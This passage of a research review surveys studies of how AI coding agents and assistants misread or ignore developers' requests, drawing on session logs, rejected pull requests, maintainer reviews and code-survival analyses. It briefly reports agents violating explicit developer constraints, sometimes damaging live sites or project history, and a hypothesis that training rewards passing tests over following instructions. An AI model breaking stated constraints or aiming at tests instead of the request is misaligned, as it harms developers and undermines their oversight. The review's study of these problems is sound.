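That is true of the shares but probably not of the rate per message. The researchers found 13.2 mismatches for every 100 developer messages in editors and 5.1 on the command line. Multiplying these rates by the shares gives a rough estimate for each form:

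| Mismatches per 100 developer messages | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| All forms | 13.2 | 5.1 |
| Constraint violation | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Misread intent | 3.7 | 1.2 |

By this estimate, constraint violations were less frequent on the command line than in editors, and misreadings were about a third as frequent. Constraint violations make up a larger share of mismatches on the command line because the other forms, especially faulty implementation, differ even more in frequency between the two settings.

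The sessions involved different agents and tasks, and developers tend to give command-line agents broader assignments, so the comparison doesn't show that command-line agents understand developers three times as well. The way the researchers collected the data explains only part of the difference in shares. Among SpecStory sessions alone, constraint violations still had a larger share on the command line (44.75%) than in editors.

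The command-line rate is also far below the 46% pushback rate for Claude Code, even though many of the sessions come from the same collection. One episode can cover several objections, and Tang and colleagues told the model to record fewer, better-supported episodes. Their rates are more useful for comparing forms of mismatch than for estimating how often developers are dissatisfied.

In 90.50% of mismatch episodes, the only harm was that the developer wasted effort or lost trust. On the command line, damage was more likely to extend beyond the code at hand, for example to a live website or the project's history.

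Only 9.33% of episodes have a resolution in the log, and in 91.49% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer had pointed it out. Tang and colleagues see this as evidence that safety depends on developers' oversight. But their method almost guarantees that the second figure will be high, since an episode counts only if the developer objects. Misreadings that the agent corrected before the developer replied would rarely appear in the data.

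### Fewer mismatches, but a larger share of broken instructions

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the fitted rate of mismatches fell by about 2.6 per 100 developer messages every 100 days. That is a steep decline, since the rate averaged 13.2 per 100 messages in editors and 5.1 on the command line.

The overall mismatch rate may have fallen because agents improved. Some of the fall may also come from a changing mix of tools, since command-line sessions, which have a much lower rate, became more common in the later months. The researchers checked whether the shares of the different forms of mismatch changed in the same way within each type of session, but they report no such check for the overall rate.

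Constraint violations grew as a share of mismatches in both editor and command-line sessions, but their number could still have fallen. If mismatches fell from 20 to 10 per 100 messages while the share of constraint violations rose from 30% to 45%, violations would fall from 6 to 4.5 per 100 messages. Tang and colleagues suggest that training more reliably rewards code that passes tests than code that follows a developer's instructions, because instruction-following is harder to measure. This would explain why faulty implementations shrank as a share while constraint violations grew, though researchers can't test the explanation with the logs.

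The share of mismatches caused by misread intent fell in the combined data but rose slightly within each of the two session types, though neither rise was statistically significant. The combined fall probably reflects the growing number of command-line sessions, where misreadings make up a smaller share of mismatches. The data show no clear sign that agents improved faster at interpreting requests than in other respects.

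## Rejected and revised pull requests from coding agents

A coding session usually involves one developer and one agent, but a pull request often involves other people too, because a project's maintainers decide which changes to merge. Suppose an outside contributor asks an agent for a new feature and the agent builds exactly that. If the maintainers don't want the feature, they will close the pull request, even though the agent understood the contributor.

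### What happens to an agent's pull request

Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe a typical case in *AIDev*. GitHub's Copilot agent opens a pull request, a human reviewer comments on the code, and the agent revises it and replies. The reviewer may then merge the change, ask for more revisions, finish the work by hand or close the pull request. Meanwhile, the project's automated checks build the program and run its tests.

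Li and colleagues collected 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) had written by August 2025. The dataset also contains comments, reviews, commits and event histories for 33,596 of them, all from projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. Most research on why developers reject agents' pull requests uses this subset.

AIDev doesn't contain the prompts that developers gave the agents. The subset has only 4,923 links between pull requests and issues, so at least 85% of its pull requests have no linked issue describing what somebody wanted. Researchers can still read the pull request descriptions, but the agents often wrote them. An agent that misreads a request for "pagination" as infinite scroll will probably describe infinite scroll, so the description will match the code and won't reveal the mistake.

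A newer dataset could help with this. In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) collected 635,886 agent sessions from public projects, with prompts and step-by-step logs, and linked them to their pull requests. Nearly all the sessions used the Copilot agent, and researchers may struggle to extract some of the context, such as a project's instruction file or the comment that started a session.

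Merge rates differ greatly between agents. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that developers had merged 71% of the pull requests in a subset of the AIDev dataset, with rates ranging from 43% for Copilot to 83% for Codex. These figures count open pull requests as not merged. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) excluded open pull requests, which raised the rate to 55% for Copilot and 86% for Codex, compared with 83% for people.

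Some developers check an agent's code before they open a pull request, while others let the agent open one straight away. A misreading caught before the pull request is opened leaves no trace on GitHub, but one caught afterward leads to a rejected pull request. So even if Codex had a lower rejection rate than Copilot, it didn't necessarily misread its users less often.

### How many rejections show an agent failure

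Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, drew a sample from AIDev projects with at least 500 stars, leaving out pull requests on which no person had commented. They read 353 rejected pull requests and sorted them into three groups:

- **Agent failure (35.7%).** The code failed the project's checks or tests, or a reviewer commented that it didn't work.
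- **Workflow reason (31.2%).** For example, the pull request duplicated another one, a different change had replaced it, or nobody had worked on it for some time.
- **No visible reason (33.1%).** Often somebody had closed the pull request without a comment.

Peralta and colleagues conclude that rejections substantially overstate agents' errors. Many rejections do have nothing to do with the quality of the code, but agent failures made up 53% of the 236 rejections with a visible reason. The size of the overstatement depends on the third of rejections with no visible reason, many of which could also be due to agent errors.

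The categories don't include misread intent. If an agent builds flawless infinite scroll but the maintainer wanted page numbers, the code still works and passes its checks. The 35.7% is therefore not an estimate of misreadings. It isn't an upper limit either, because some of the unexplained closures may be misreadings.

### Other attempts to classify rejections

At least five other teams have read rejected pull requests by hand. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests written with Claude Code with 567 human ones from the same developers and projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent's pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones, which left 92 rejected agent pull requests to read. Nakashima and colleagues applied that study's categories to 109 rejected pull requests from each of AIDev's five agents and 109 from people. Ehsani and colleagues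 sampled 600 rejected pull requests from the five agents, of which 562 were still accessible.

Two papers look only at bug fixes in AIDev. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) identifies 14 reasons for rejection, and *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) identifies 12.

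| Study | Rejected pull requests | No visible reason | Most common visible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 from Claude Code | 64.1% | Different solution chosen (12.0%), opened only to run checks (5.4%) |
| Nakashima and colleagues, agents | 545 from five agents | 69.0% | Different solution chosen (9.2%), inactivity (7.5%) |
| Nakashima and colleagues, people | 109 | 62.4% | Different solution chosen (15.6%), obsolete (5.5%), poor design (5.5%) |
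| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 from five agents | 40.6% (no meaningful human review) | Duplicate (25.3%), failed checks (17.6%) |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 fixes from four agents | 49.3% | Inactivity (17.3%), the agent broke down (7.5%) |
| Alam and colleagues | 326 fixes from five agents | 4.0% | Another pull request fixed it (22.1%), failed tests (18.1%) |

The share of rejected pull requests without a visible reason ranges from 4% to 69% across studies. Differences between the samples explain some of this range, but the two studies of bug fixes used the same dataset, and Alam and colleagues still got 4% while Abujadallah and colleagues got 49%. Alam and colleagues included Codex and the other team did not, but leaving Codex out would raise the 4% only to about 6%. More likely, the teams drew different conclusions from similar traces. Alam and colleagues followed links to other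 issues and pull requests to see whether somebody else had already fixed the bug, and this was the most common reason they found for rejection.

The two studies differ most on Codex. Nakashima and colleagues found no explanation for 83% of its rejected pull requests, while Alam and colleagues assigned a reason to nearly all of its rejected fixes, usually failed tests. Failed tests are easy to find in a closed pull request, but they may not be why the developer closed it.

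Pull requests written by people are also often closed without explanation, so an unexplained closure isn't a reaction specific to AI. In two smaller samples of AI-generated pull requests, 38.8% of closures were unexplained in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), as were 27 of 60 in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026).

Watanabe and colleagues found feedback on only 33 of the 92 rejected pull requests. About 22 of those 33 fall under project context, such as a different solution or a pull request too large to review. Their conclusion that most rejections come from project context and not from flaws in the code is therefore true only of the rejections with feedback. The two researchers who assigned the reasons agreed only moderately before they discussed their differences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49.

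### Where misreadings could appear

Abujadallah and colleagues classify two of the 306 rejected fixes as based on an incorrect understanding of the requirements, a category that closely matches misread intent.

Four of Ehsani and colleagues' categories could include misreadings: 24 unwanted features, 19 incorrect implementations, 9 cases in which the agent ignored or misunderstood a reviewer, and 7 descriptions that misunderstood the task. These total 59 of the 562, or about 10%. That count is generous, because the complaint about one of the "unwanted features" was that it was too much to review, and an incorrect implementation may just contain a bug.

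Even 10% is well below the 27% of mismatches in agent sessions that Tang and colleagues labelled as misread intent. The figures have different bases, but a lower share in pull requests would make sense because developers can correct a misreading during the session, before a pull request is opened. A maintainer who never saw the prompt also can't easily tell whether the agent misread it or the contributor asked for the wrong thing.

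### "We solved this another way"

Studies can classify similar closures differently, as a matter of process or as a problem with the agent's approach. One team closed a Claude Code pull request because it was "solving the underlying question in a different way", which Watanabe and colleagues classified under project context. Another developer closed a Copilot fix, saying the team "went a different way". Abujadallah and colleagues labelled this *wrong approach*, which they class as an implementation problem. They recommend that developers tell agents which approaches to use or avoid, so they treat the team's preference as something the agent's instructions should have included.

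The boundary is unclear even within their scheme. They define a wrong approach as one where an alternative implementation resolved the issue. But they call a pull request *superseded*, and class it as a question of relevance, if a developer closes it in favour of another. Alam and colleagues likewise treat a fix that another pull request made unnecessary as a matter of priorities, and Peralta and colleagues count it as a workflow reason.

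Suppose the online shop's customer page loads slowly, and a developer asks an agent to speed it up. The agent stores a copy of the list so that the page doesn't have to fetch it each time. The developer closes the pull request and writes, "We solved this another way," because the team has reorganised the database instead. Several histories would fit:

- The team had always wanted to fix the database, because customers must never see an outdated list. The developer forgot to mention this.
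- A colleague happened to be working on the database and finished first.
- The team had no preference until they compared the two solutions.

Of the three histories, only the one with the forgotten requirement is a case of unstated intent. The closing comment fits all three, so the label depends on the researchers' classification scheme.

### Revisions before a merge

Merged pull requests may also contain corrections. Of the 364 that Peralta and colleagues read, 15.4% were revised during review. In half of these, the agent revised its code after reviewer feedback, and in the other half, reviewers added their own commits. The reviewers mostly dealt with project conventions, missing tests and the setup of automated checks, and less often with the core of the change.

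In the Claude Code study, Watanabe and colleagues found a much higher figure, with 45.1% of the merged pull requests changed after the first submission. They counted any later commit by a reviewer, the developer or the agent, even if it didn't respond to a comment. Peralta and colleagues instead looked for visible involvement by a reviewer, which they found in 29 of 49 merged pull requests for Copilot but only 1 of 167 for Codex.

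Revision is normal with or without an agent. In the same comparison, 41.5% of the human pull requests were also revised before the merge, which was not a statistically significant difference from the agent pull requests. The amount of revision was similar too.

Watanabe and colleagues classified what changed in the 214 revised pull requests, often giving one pull request several labels:

| Type of revision | Share | Example |
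|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 47.7% | A failed file operation now stops the program, where before it only produced a warning |
| Documentation | 29.0% | Someone removes installation instructions that the change has made obsolete |
| Restructuring | 27.1% | Duplicated start-up code moves into one shared module |
| Style | 23.4% | Unused imports disappear |
| Housekeeping | 21.0% | The version number goes up for a new release |
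| New feature | 15.4% | Review comments can now cover several lines |

Some of these changes may reflect wishes that the developer never stated. A short request would probably not specify whether a failed file operation should stop the program or just produce a warning. The label "bug fix" doesn't show that this was a choice about behaviour. The version number, by contrast, follows from the project's release routine, regardless of what the developer wanted from the feature.

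### When maintainers must give a reason

Reviewers may also judge code differently if they know an agent wrote it. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, only 4 of the 60 closures explicitly concerned the use of an agent. But within the same projects, developers merged pull requests that disclosed an agent 6 to 12 percentage points less often, and the type of change didn't account for the gap. They merged pull requests with undisclosed agents about as often as others for most types of change. Unspoken distrust could explain this, or a difference between developers who disclose an agent and those who don't.

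METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, avoided many of these problems with a staged review (METR, 2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to resolve real GitHub issues and automated tests grade the result. Four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 agent-written changes for 95 issues. The agents used five models from 2024 and 2025.

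The maintainers reviewed only code that had passed the benchmark's tests. Nobody told them whether a person or an AI had written it, though they may sometimes have guessed. They had to accept each pull request or request changes, and choose a main reason for each rejection. In this setting, a pull request could not be closed for inactivity, because of a duplicate, or without explanation.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, which their projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% and asked for changes to the rest. Standards may have changed since then, and reviewers differ in taste. Whatever the reason, a single rejection is a noisy measure of what a project's maintainers want.

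METR treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get 50%. After this correction, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than those from the automated tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the agents, because they had one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, while the human solutions had already been through review. METR expects that better prompts could solve many of the problems, and doesn't present the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The maintainers had no automated checks to help them, but they also ignored missing tests, which favoured the agents.

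Some rejections were for *core functionality*, meaning the change had bugs or did not correctly resolve the issue. Misreadings would belong in this category, since an agent can pass every test and still solve a different problem from the one the maintainer sees in the issue, but so would ordinary bugs that the tests missed. Other changes broke unrelated code.

The remaining main reason was *code quality*, which covers verbose code and departures from the project's standards. Bug reports seldom mention these standards, but GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than Anthropic's models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in this respect. All the models worked from the same set of issues, so missing information can't fully explain the failures, and a model can meet at least some of the standards without being told them.

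### What the agent could have known

Many reasons for closing or revising a pull request were within the agent's reach, and others were not.

| Reason | Could the agent have found out? |
|---|---|
| The code fails the project's tests | Usually, by running them |
| The project has its own way of doing the task | Usually, from the existing code |
| Project policy rules out the change | Yes, if the policy is in writing |
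| Another pull request does the same thing | Only if it was already open |
| The maintainers find the change too large to review | Sometimes, from guidelines or past reviews |
| The team later chooses a different solution | No |
| The necessary information is in a private repository | No, unless somebody provides access |
| The developer only wanted to try out the agent | Only if the developer mentioned it |

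The Claude Code study includes two clear cases in which the agent could have known the reason for rejection. Maintainers closed one pull request because it bypassed the project's own mechanism for storing data, and another after pointing to the project's written policy. Reviewers also sometimes direct agents to code the agents could have found. Farrag (2026) found in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that 6.5% of review comments on agents' pull requests name existing code outside the change.

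Nakashima and colleagues found two Copilot pull requests that failed because the agent could not access information it needed, such as private data or files in another repository, so understanding the request better would not have helped.

By a rough count from Ehsani and colleagues' categories, 144 of the 562 rejections (26%) involved failed checks, incorrect or incomplete code, the wrong branch or mishandled review instructions. In principle, the agent could have discovered most of these problems before a person had to reject the work. Another 142 were duplicates, and whether the agent could have discovered the duplication depends on which pull request came first.

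An agent cannot always act on information it could have found. Four of the rejections involved licensing, including one where the project required contributors to sign an agreement, which a person has to do even if the agent has read the requirement.

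## Changes to agent code after it is merged

A merge doesn't prove that the agent understood the request. A reviewer at the online shop may not notice that the customer page sorts by first name, and somebody may correct the sort order weeks later. If reviewers often overlook such misreadings, one might expect agent code to change sooner after a merge than code written by people.

The software analytics company GitClear reported that, as AI assistants spread, developers were reverting or updating a growing share of new lines of code within two weeks. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested whether coding agents produce such short-lived code.

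### Following each line until it changes

The researchers used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. They measured how long each line of code survived, from when a developer merged the pull request until a later commit changed or deleted the line. Many lines were still unchanged when the observation period ended on 31 December 2025. The researchers counted these lines as having survived at least until then, without assuming that they would never change.

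A *hazard ratio* compares how quickly the lines in two groups change. If developers change 100 of every 10,000 still untouched human lines on a given day, a hazard ratio of 0.83 means that they change about 83 of every 10,000 still untouched agent lines that day. A ratio below 1 means that agent lines tend to change later than human lines, and a ratio above 1 means that they tend to change sooner.

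The study followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 AIDev projects, each for at least five months. Some projects rewrite code more often than others, so the main analysis compared agent lines only with human lines in the same project. It also gave every pull request the same weight, however many lines it added. The weighting affects Devin's result because its largest pull request supplied about 42% of its lines, and few of those lines ever changed. By the end of the period, 24% of Devin's lines had changed if every line counts equally, but 38% if every pull request does.

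Agent lines changed later than human lines, with a hazard ratio of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). The difference came mainly from Copilot and Codex, while Devin's ratio of 0.95 was not clearly different from 1. When every line counted equally, the ratio for all agents was 0.91 (interval 0.69 to 1.20), which was also not clearly different from 1.

The ratio was 1.01 in the first two weeks, which is almost no difference. Obvious misreadings would probably come to light in this period, as people start to use a new feature. After the first 90 days, the ratio was 0.65.

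Developers also seemed to change agent and human code for similar reasons. Rahman and colleagues classified the later commits by keywords in their messages and labelled 35.6% of those that changed agent code as bug fixes, against 32.5% for human code. Small details of this method can create false differences. When the researchers let keywords match parts of words, "auth", meant to catch security work, also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to commit messages, and the share of testing and security changes to agent code rose from 3.9% to 29.7%.

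These results make it unlikely that developers routinely throw merged agent code away, but they are weaker evidence that the agents understood what developers wanted. The study includes only merged code, so reviewers had already removed some of the misreadings. How long code lasts also depends on which file it is in, so a misreading can survive for a long time in a file that nobody opens. A file's size and recent history were better predictors of whether it would change than the words in its code.

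### Eighty-eight versions of the comparison

Other researchers had reached different conclusions about how long agent code lasts. To find out how much the method affects the result, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, went back to the same pull requests in November 2026 and ran 88 versions of the analysis. Half covered Devin, and the rest covered Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which the researchers call human-supervised because a developer directs them to some degree.

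The table gives two counts of the conclusions. The first accounts for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together, and the second treats every line as independent.

| Agents | Lines in one project | Agent code changed later | No clear difference | Agent code changed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-supervised | Related | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Human-supervised | Independent | 42 | 0 | 2 |
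| Devin | Related | 1 | 40 | 3 |
| Devin | Independent | 16 | 6 | 22 |

For the human-supervised agents, the choices changed the size of the effect but rarely its direction, with 42 of the 44 estimates below 1. Both exceptions used a method that tracks a line by its line number and often mistakes a moved line for a changed one. In a manual check, only about 36% of the changes it reported were real. Copilot accounts for most of the effect, since it was the only agent whose code clearly outlasted human code in the same projects.

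For Devin, an analyst could get any of the three answers, in large part depending on whether lines are assumed to be independent. Suppose a developer at the online shop runs an automatic formatter that alters 500 lines in one commit. If the analyst treats the lines as independent, this counts as 500 pieces of evidence that the code was short-lived, although the developer made only one decision. In one comparison across all projects, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90, with an interval of 0.88 to 0.91 when lines were treated as independent and 0.43 to 1.89 when they were treated as related.

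Treating lines as independent is hard to justify here, so the rows that treat them as related are more trustworthy. Those rows mostly show that the data can't answer the question for Devin. Only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code, and a comparison within those projects could reliably detect only differences of about threefold or more.

Another choice is whether to count third-party code that developers copy into a project and files that tools generate. Updating a copied library can change thousands of lines at once. In this data, 96% of such lines belonged to human pull requests, and most of them to a single file. Including these lines made agent code look far more durable, with 46.5% of all human lines changed and hazard ratios just under 0.4 for both groups of agents. Without them, only 25.0% of human lines changed and both ratios were about 0.9. A library update has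 nothing to do with whether anybody understood a request, so it makes sense to leave these lines out.

### Does agent code need more repairs?

Repairs are more relevant to misread intent than changes in general, and agent code may be repaired more often than human code. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Agent and human lines changed at similar rates overall, with a hazard ratio of 1.11 (0.85 to 1.45). But for corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts), the ratio was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12). After 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

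Rahman and colleagues repeated this analysis on their own data and also found no clear overall difference. For corrective changes, the ratio was 0.68 when they labelled commits mainly by keyword and 1.37 when they used language models, but neither was clearly different from 1. The 0.68 is weak evidence against Xia and Miller's result because the keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.38). Xia and Miller's mixture of rules and a language model reached a kappa of 0.94 on a sample of 100 commits. The 1.37 is close to Xia and Miller's result but too uncertain to confirm it.

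Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, measured repairs more directly. For each merged pull request, they looked for a later one within 30 days that had a "fix" label and edited at least one of the same files. They found such a follow-up for 22.9% of the agents' pull requests. Two people read a sample of these follow-ups, and a language model judged the rest, to see whether they repaired something the earlier change had introduced. Only 4.5% of the agents' pull requests had such a repair, so most of the apparent fixes concerned something else.

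In a comparison over the same period, 3.68% of the agents' pull requests and 2.34% of human ones needed a repair. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents (1.10 to 2.39). The follow-up by Rahman and colleagues counted any change to the code and did not identify verified repairs, so it can't be used to check this result.

Three other studies that the follow-up re-ran give a more mixed picture:

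- Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that no agent's code needed more follow-up commits per changed line than human code over 90 days. The revert rate was 6.1% for Codex, 11.5% for people and 14.5% for Devin. Kraishan searched for revert messages among later commits to each pull request's most-changed file, so some of these commits may have undone a different change.
- Sawada, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, found that files created by agents received less maintenance than human files. Developers mostly extended the agents' files with new features, while they mostly fixed bugs in the human ones. This is roughly the opposite of Xia and Miller's result, but the study counted later commits to a whole file, including any that left the agent's own lines alone.
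- Popescu and colleagues found that people's commits kept all their added lines more often than agents' commits did, over periods of up to three weeks. When Rahman and colleagues compared code only within the same projects, Copilot was the one agent that differed from people, and its code lasted longer.

The studies suggest that merged agent code changes about as often as human code but may need somewhat more repairs. Both studies that compared repairs within the same projects found more for agent code. The absolute difference was small, a little over one percentage point in each study, although one counted lines and the other counted pull requests.

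Review probably prevents some later changes. Xia and Miller found that the rate at which agent lines changed, relative to human lines, was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. Reviewers may be catching mismatches that would otherwise come to light later. But the figure covers changes of every kind, and projects that skip reviews may also differ in other ways.

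### What a later change reveals about intent

None of these studies has a category for misread intent. The usual labels separate bug fixes from new features, improvements and preventive work, and a change that corrects a misreading could fall under several of them.

Suppose three weeks after the shop's customer page goes live, a developer replaces `first_name` with `last_name` and writes "Fix customer sorting". The developer may have wanted surnames from the start and only just noticed the mistake. The accounts department may have started using the page and asked for the same order as in its own records, which is a new requirement. Or the page may have crashed on customers with no first name, which is a bug. The code and the message would be the same in all three cases, and most keyword rules would classify the change as a bug fix because the message contains the word "fix".

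A commit in the project lingo.dev shows how misleading the word "fix" can be. Its message begins with "fix" and describes a code style update to make a failing automated check pass. The commit was the first change to 128 lines that Devin had written, and in 111 of them it altered only names, values or formatting. The keyword rules labelled it a bug fix, while two of the three language models classified it as an improvement. It looks most like a mismatch with a project convention, which neither label captures. People also find these categories hard to apply, as two human raters in the follow-up agreed only moderately well (a kappa of 0.68).

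An early change isn't necessarily a correction. When Devin changed its own merged code, it typically did so within three days. One of the researchers compared 20 of these changes with the original pull requests and found that 14 belonged to the same work. Seven continued the same feature or fix, and seven were the next item in a series of similar tasks. These changes may be the next step in the work, like many of the edits that developers make minutes after accepting a completion.

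The best evidence of a misreading discovered late would be a verified repair together with a record of the developer's original request. AIDev has no prompts, but the repairs may offer another source of evidence. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the code also opened 69.6% of the pull requests that repaired it, although people made about 88% of all commits changing agent code in the follow-up. When an agent makes a repair, a developer has often told it what was wrong. That message could show whether the developer was reporting a bug, asking for something new or explaining what they had originally meant. Datasets such as AgentLogs, which link agents' sessions to their pull requests, could make some of these messages available.

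## What developers say and do in surveys and observed sessions

Researchers can ask developers why they made an edit, such as replacing `first_name` with `last_name`. Surveys can reach hundreds of developers but depend on what they remember. In an observed session, a researcher can ask about a particular edit minutes after it happened, but there are usually only a couple of dozen participants, and they work on a task that somebody else chose.

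### Reasons in early surveys

For *A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants*, Liang, Yang and Myers (2024) surveyed 410 developers in January 2023, most of whom used Copilot. Those who didn't use an assistant at least once a month rated possible reasons for not using one. The reason they most often rated important was that the tools' code didn't meet certain functional requirements or non-functional ones, such as speed or security (54%). The next was difficulty controlling the tool to get the output they wanted (48%).

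The researchers also asked users why they gave up on generated code. Among those who did, 43% said the code often failed to perform the intended action, and 34% said it often missed a requirement. These are percentages of users, so they don't show how much of the discarded code did the wrong thing.

Developers could give either answer for reasons other than misread intent. The developer at the online shop could say that the code "didn't perform the intended action" if the page sorted by first name, but also if it crashed. A developer could also complain about a missed requirement without ever having mentioned it.

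The complaint about control is closer to a communication problem. In the same survey, 30% of users said they often didn't know which part of their input had influenced the output. These users can't tell whether to reword the comment, rename the function or change the code above it. This may be why more users said they often fixed the generated code (62%) than changed the input (40%). The logs of Google's Transform Code show a similar preference after a rejected edit.

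The researchers asked people to think of one specific project to help them remember, but they still treat the percentages as a guide to how much each problem matters to developers, not how often it occurs. The sample is a bigger weakness. They invited 10,530 GitHub users who had shown an interest in projects related to Copilot or Tabnine, another completion tool, and about 4% replied. This sample probably contains few people who dislike the tools, yet the 54% figure describes people who don't use them.

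Sergeyuk, Golubev and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI-Based Coding Assistants in Practice*, asked 481 programmers to explain in their own words why they didn't use assistants for parts of their work. Inaccurate output and a lack of context were among the most common reasons. Wanting to feel in control and not needing help were too, and a developer who feels no need for help may ignore even a perfect suggestion.

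### Accepting now and thinking later

The study in *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) relied much less on long-term memory. In it, 21 programmers at a large organisation worked with Copilot for up to 20 minutes each. Immediately afterwards, each programmer watched a recording of the session and labelled what they had been doing between one logged event and the next, choosing from 12 states such as checking a suggestion, writing new code, crafting a prompt or editing the last suggestion.

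In the state most relevant here, *deferring thought*, a programmer accepts a suggestion without fully checking it and plans to check it later. Some programmers do this because grey preview text is hard to read, as Sahoo and colleagues suspected. Others want to see where the suggestion leads. In one example, Copilot writes a class one line at a time, and an early line calls a function that doesn't exist yet. The programmer can't judge that line until Copilot has suggested the rest.

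Participants later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted before checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. Putting off the check may not have caused the difference, because people may be more likely to do so when a suggestion is incomplete and needs more work anyway. Length doesn't seem to explain the difference, since suggestions in the two groups were about the same length.

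Mozannar and colleagues conclude that deferring thought inflates acceptance rates. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Participants accepted 34% of 1,024 suggestions, or about 350, and labelled 61 moments as deferred thought. If each of those moments was one accepted suggestion, about one acceptance in six came before the programmer had judged the suggestion. Excluding those suggestions would lower the acceptance rate only to about 30%.

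Deferral therefore changes what an acceptance means more than it changes the acceptance rate. The log records an acceptance before the programmer has decided whether to keep the code, and the programmer later edits it, deletes it or leaves it as it is. Participants checked the suggestion immediately in only 53% of cases. In the rest they did something else first, which makes it easier for misread intent to go unnoticed. Mozannar and colleagues recommend measuring how much accepted code remains after, for example, ten minutes, as GitHub already did for Copilot.

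The labels are less informative about rejections. Participants accepted only 7% of the suggestions that appeared while they were writing new code, but this figure is low partly because of the method. Typing something different is one way to reject a Copilot suggestion, and the labelling rules required a typing label whenever somebody typed, even if they had first stopped to read the suggestion. The figure therefore suggests, but does not establish, that participants were typing past suggestions.

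One participant, working with a table of correlations between features of a dataset, wrote the comment "print the indices of the max value excluding 1 in corr". Copilot suggested code that returned the largest values instead of their positions, and the participant didn't accept it. Because the participant had asked for indices, this was an instruction violation and not a misreading.

The participant then wrote "print the two features most correlated" and accepted the next suggestion, which searched for the largest value in the whole table. In a table of correlations, that value is normally 1, because every feature correlates perfectly with itself. The participant had excluded those 1s in the first comment but didn't mention them in the second. Unless the participant had already removed them or later fixed the line, the accepted code was wrong too.

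### Reasons given shortly after an edit

In *How far are AI-powered programming assistants from meeting developers' needs?*, Tan, Long and colleagues (2024) recorded 27 computer science students in January 2024 as they worked on Python tasks with Copilot, Tabnine or CodeGeeX. The researchers' software picked out moments when a student had accepted, rejected or changed a suggestion, and an interviewer played the student the clip and asked why.

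All 27 students said they accepted suggestions that did what the task required. The table shows how many gave each main reason for rejecting or changing a suggestion.

| Reason | Rejecting | Changing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format or similar details | 3 | 8 |
| Flawed or incomplete logic | 3 | 8 |
| Other errors in the code | – | 5 |
| Irrelevant code | 4 | – |
| The student was typing too fast to use it | 4 | – |
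| The code needed optimising | – | 4 |
| Different coding style | 3 | 3 |
| Mistakes in the surrounding code | – | 3 |
| The tool misread the student's intention | 1 | – |

The study's summary lists format, logic and style as the primary reasons for changing code, although more students mentioned errors or optimisation than style.

Only one student explicitly said that the tool had misread them. They had written a comment and wanted code to follow it, but the tool continued the comment. Misreadings may have been more common than this, because some of the "irrelevant" code may have resulted from them and the interviews covered only a small selection of moments. The students rejected more than 1,800 suggestions, while the reasons for rejection add up to 20 mentions.

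The wording of the question also affects the answers. When the interviewers asked about difficulties in general, 12 students complained that the tools understood natural language poorly. They may have been thinking of features that take typed requests, while most of the clips probably showed ordinary completions.

The students who blamed the surrounding code are an unusual case. The tool had based its suggestions on code that already contained a mistake, so the students had to correct the suggestions as well. An analyst who saw only the edit history could easily conclude that the tool had misunderstood the task, when it had followed the existing code too closely.

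The assigned tasks probably made format problems more common. The researchers' platform ran preset tests on the students' programs, and students could resubmit until they passed, so the output had to match the specification. In their own projects, the students might have been happy with the tool's format. Assigned tasks are useful for studying intent, however, because the goal is written down before the tool suggests anything, so a changed goal is a less likely explanation for an edit. But these short exercises had no team and few established conventions, so they can't show how often a suggestion clashes with either.

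### Code that survives to the end of a task

In *Cracking CodeWhisperer*, the second group of ten students worked through three sets of Python tasks of increasing difficulty while a plugin logged their typing. The researchers compared the lines CodeWhisperer inserted with the programs the students submitted. The share of inserted lines that survived rose from 39% in the first set to 58% in the second and 65% in the third.

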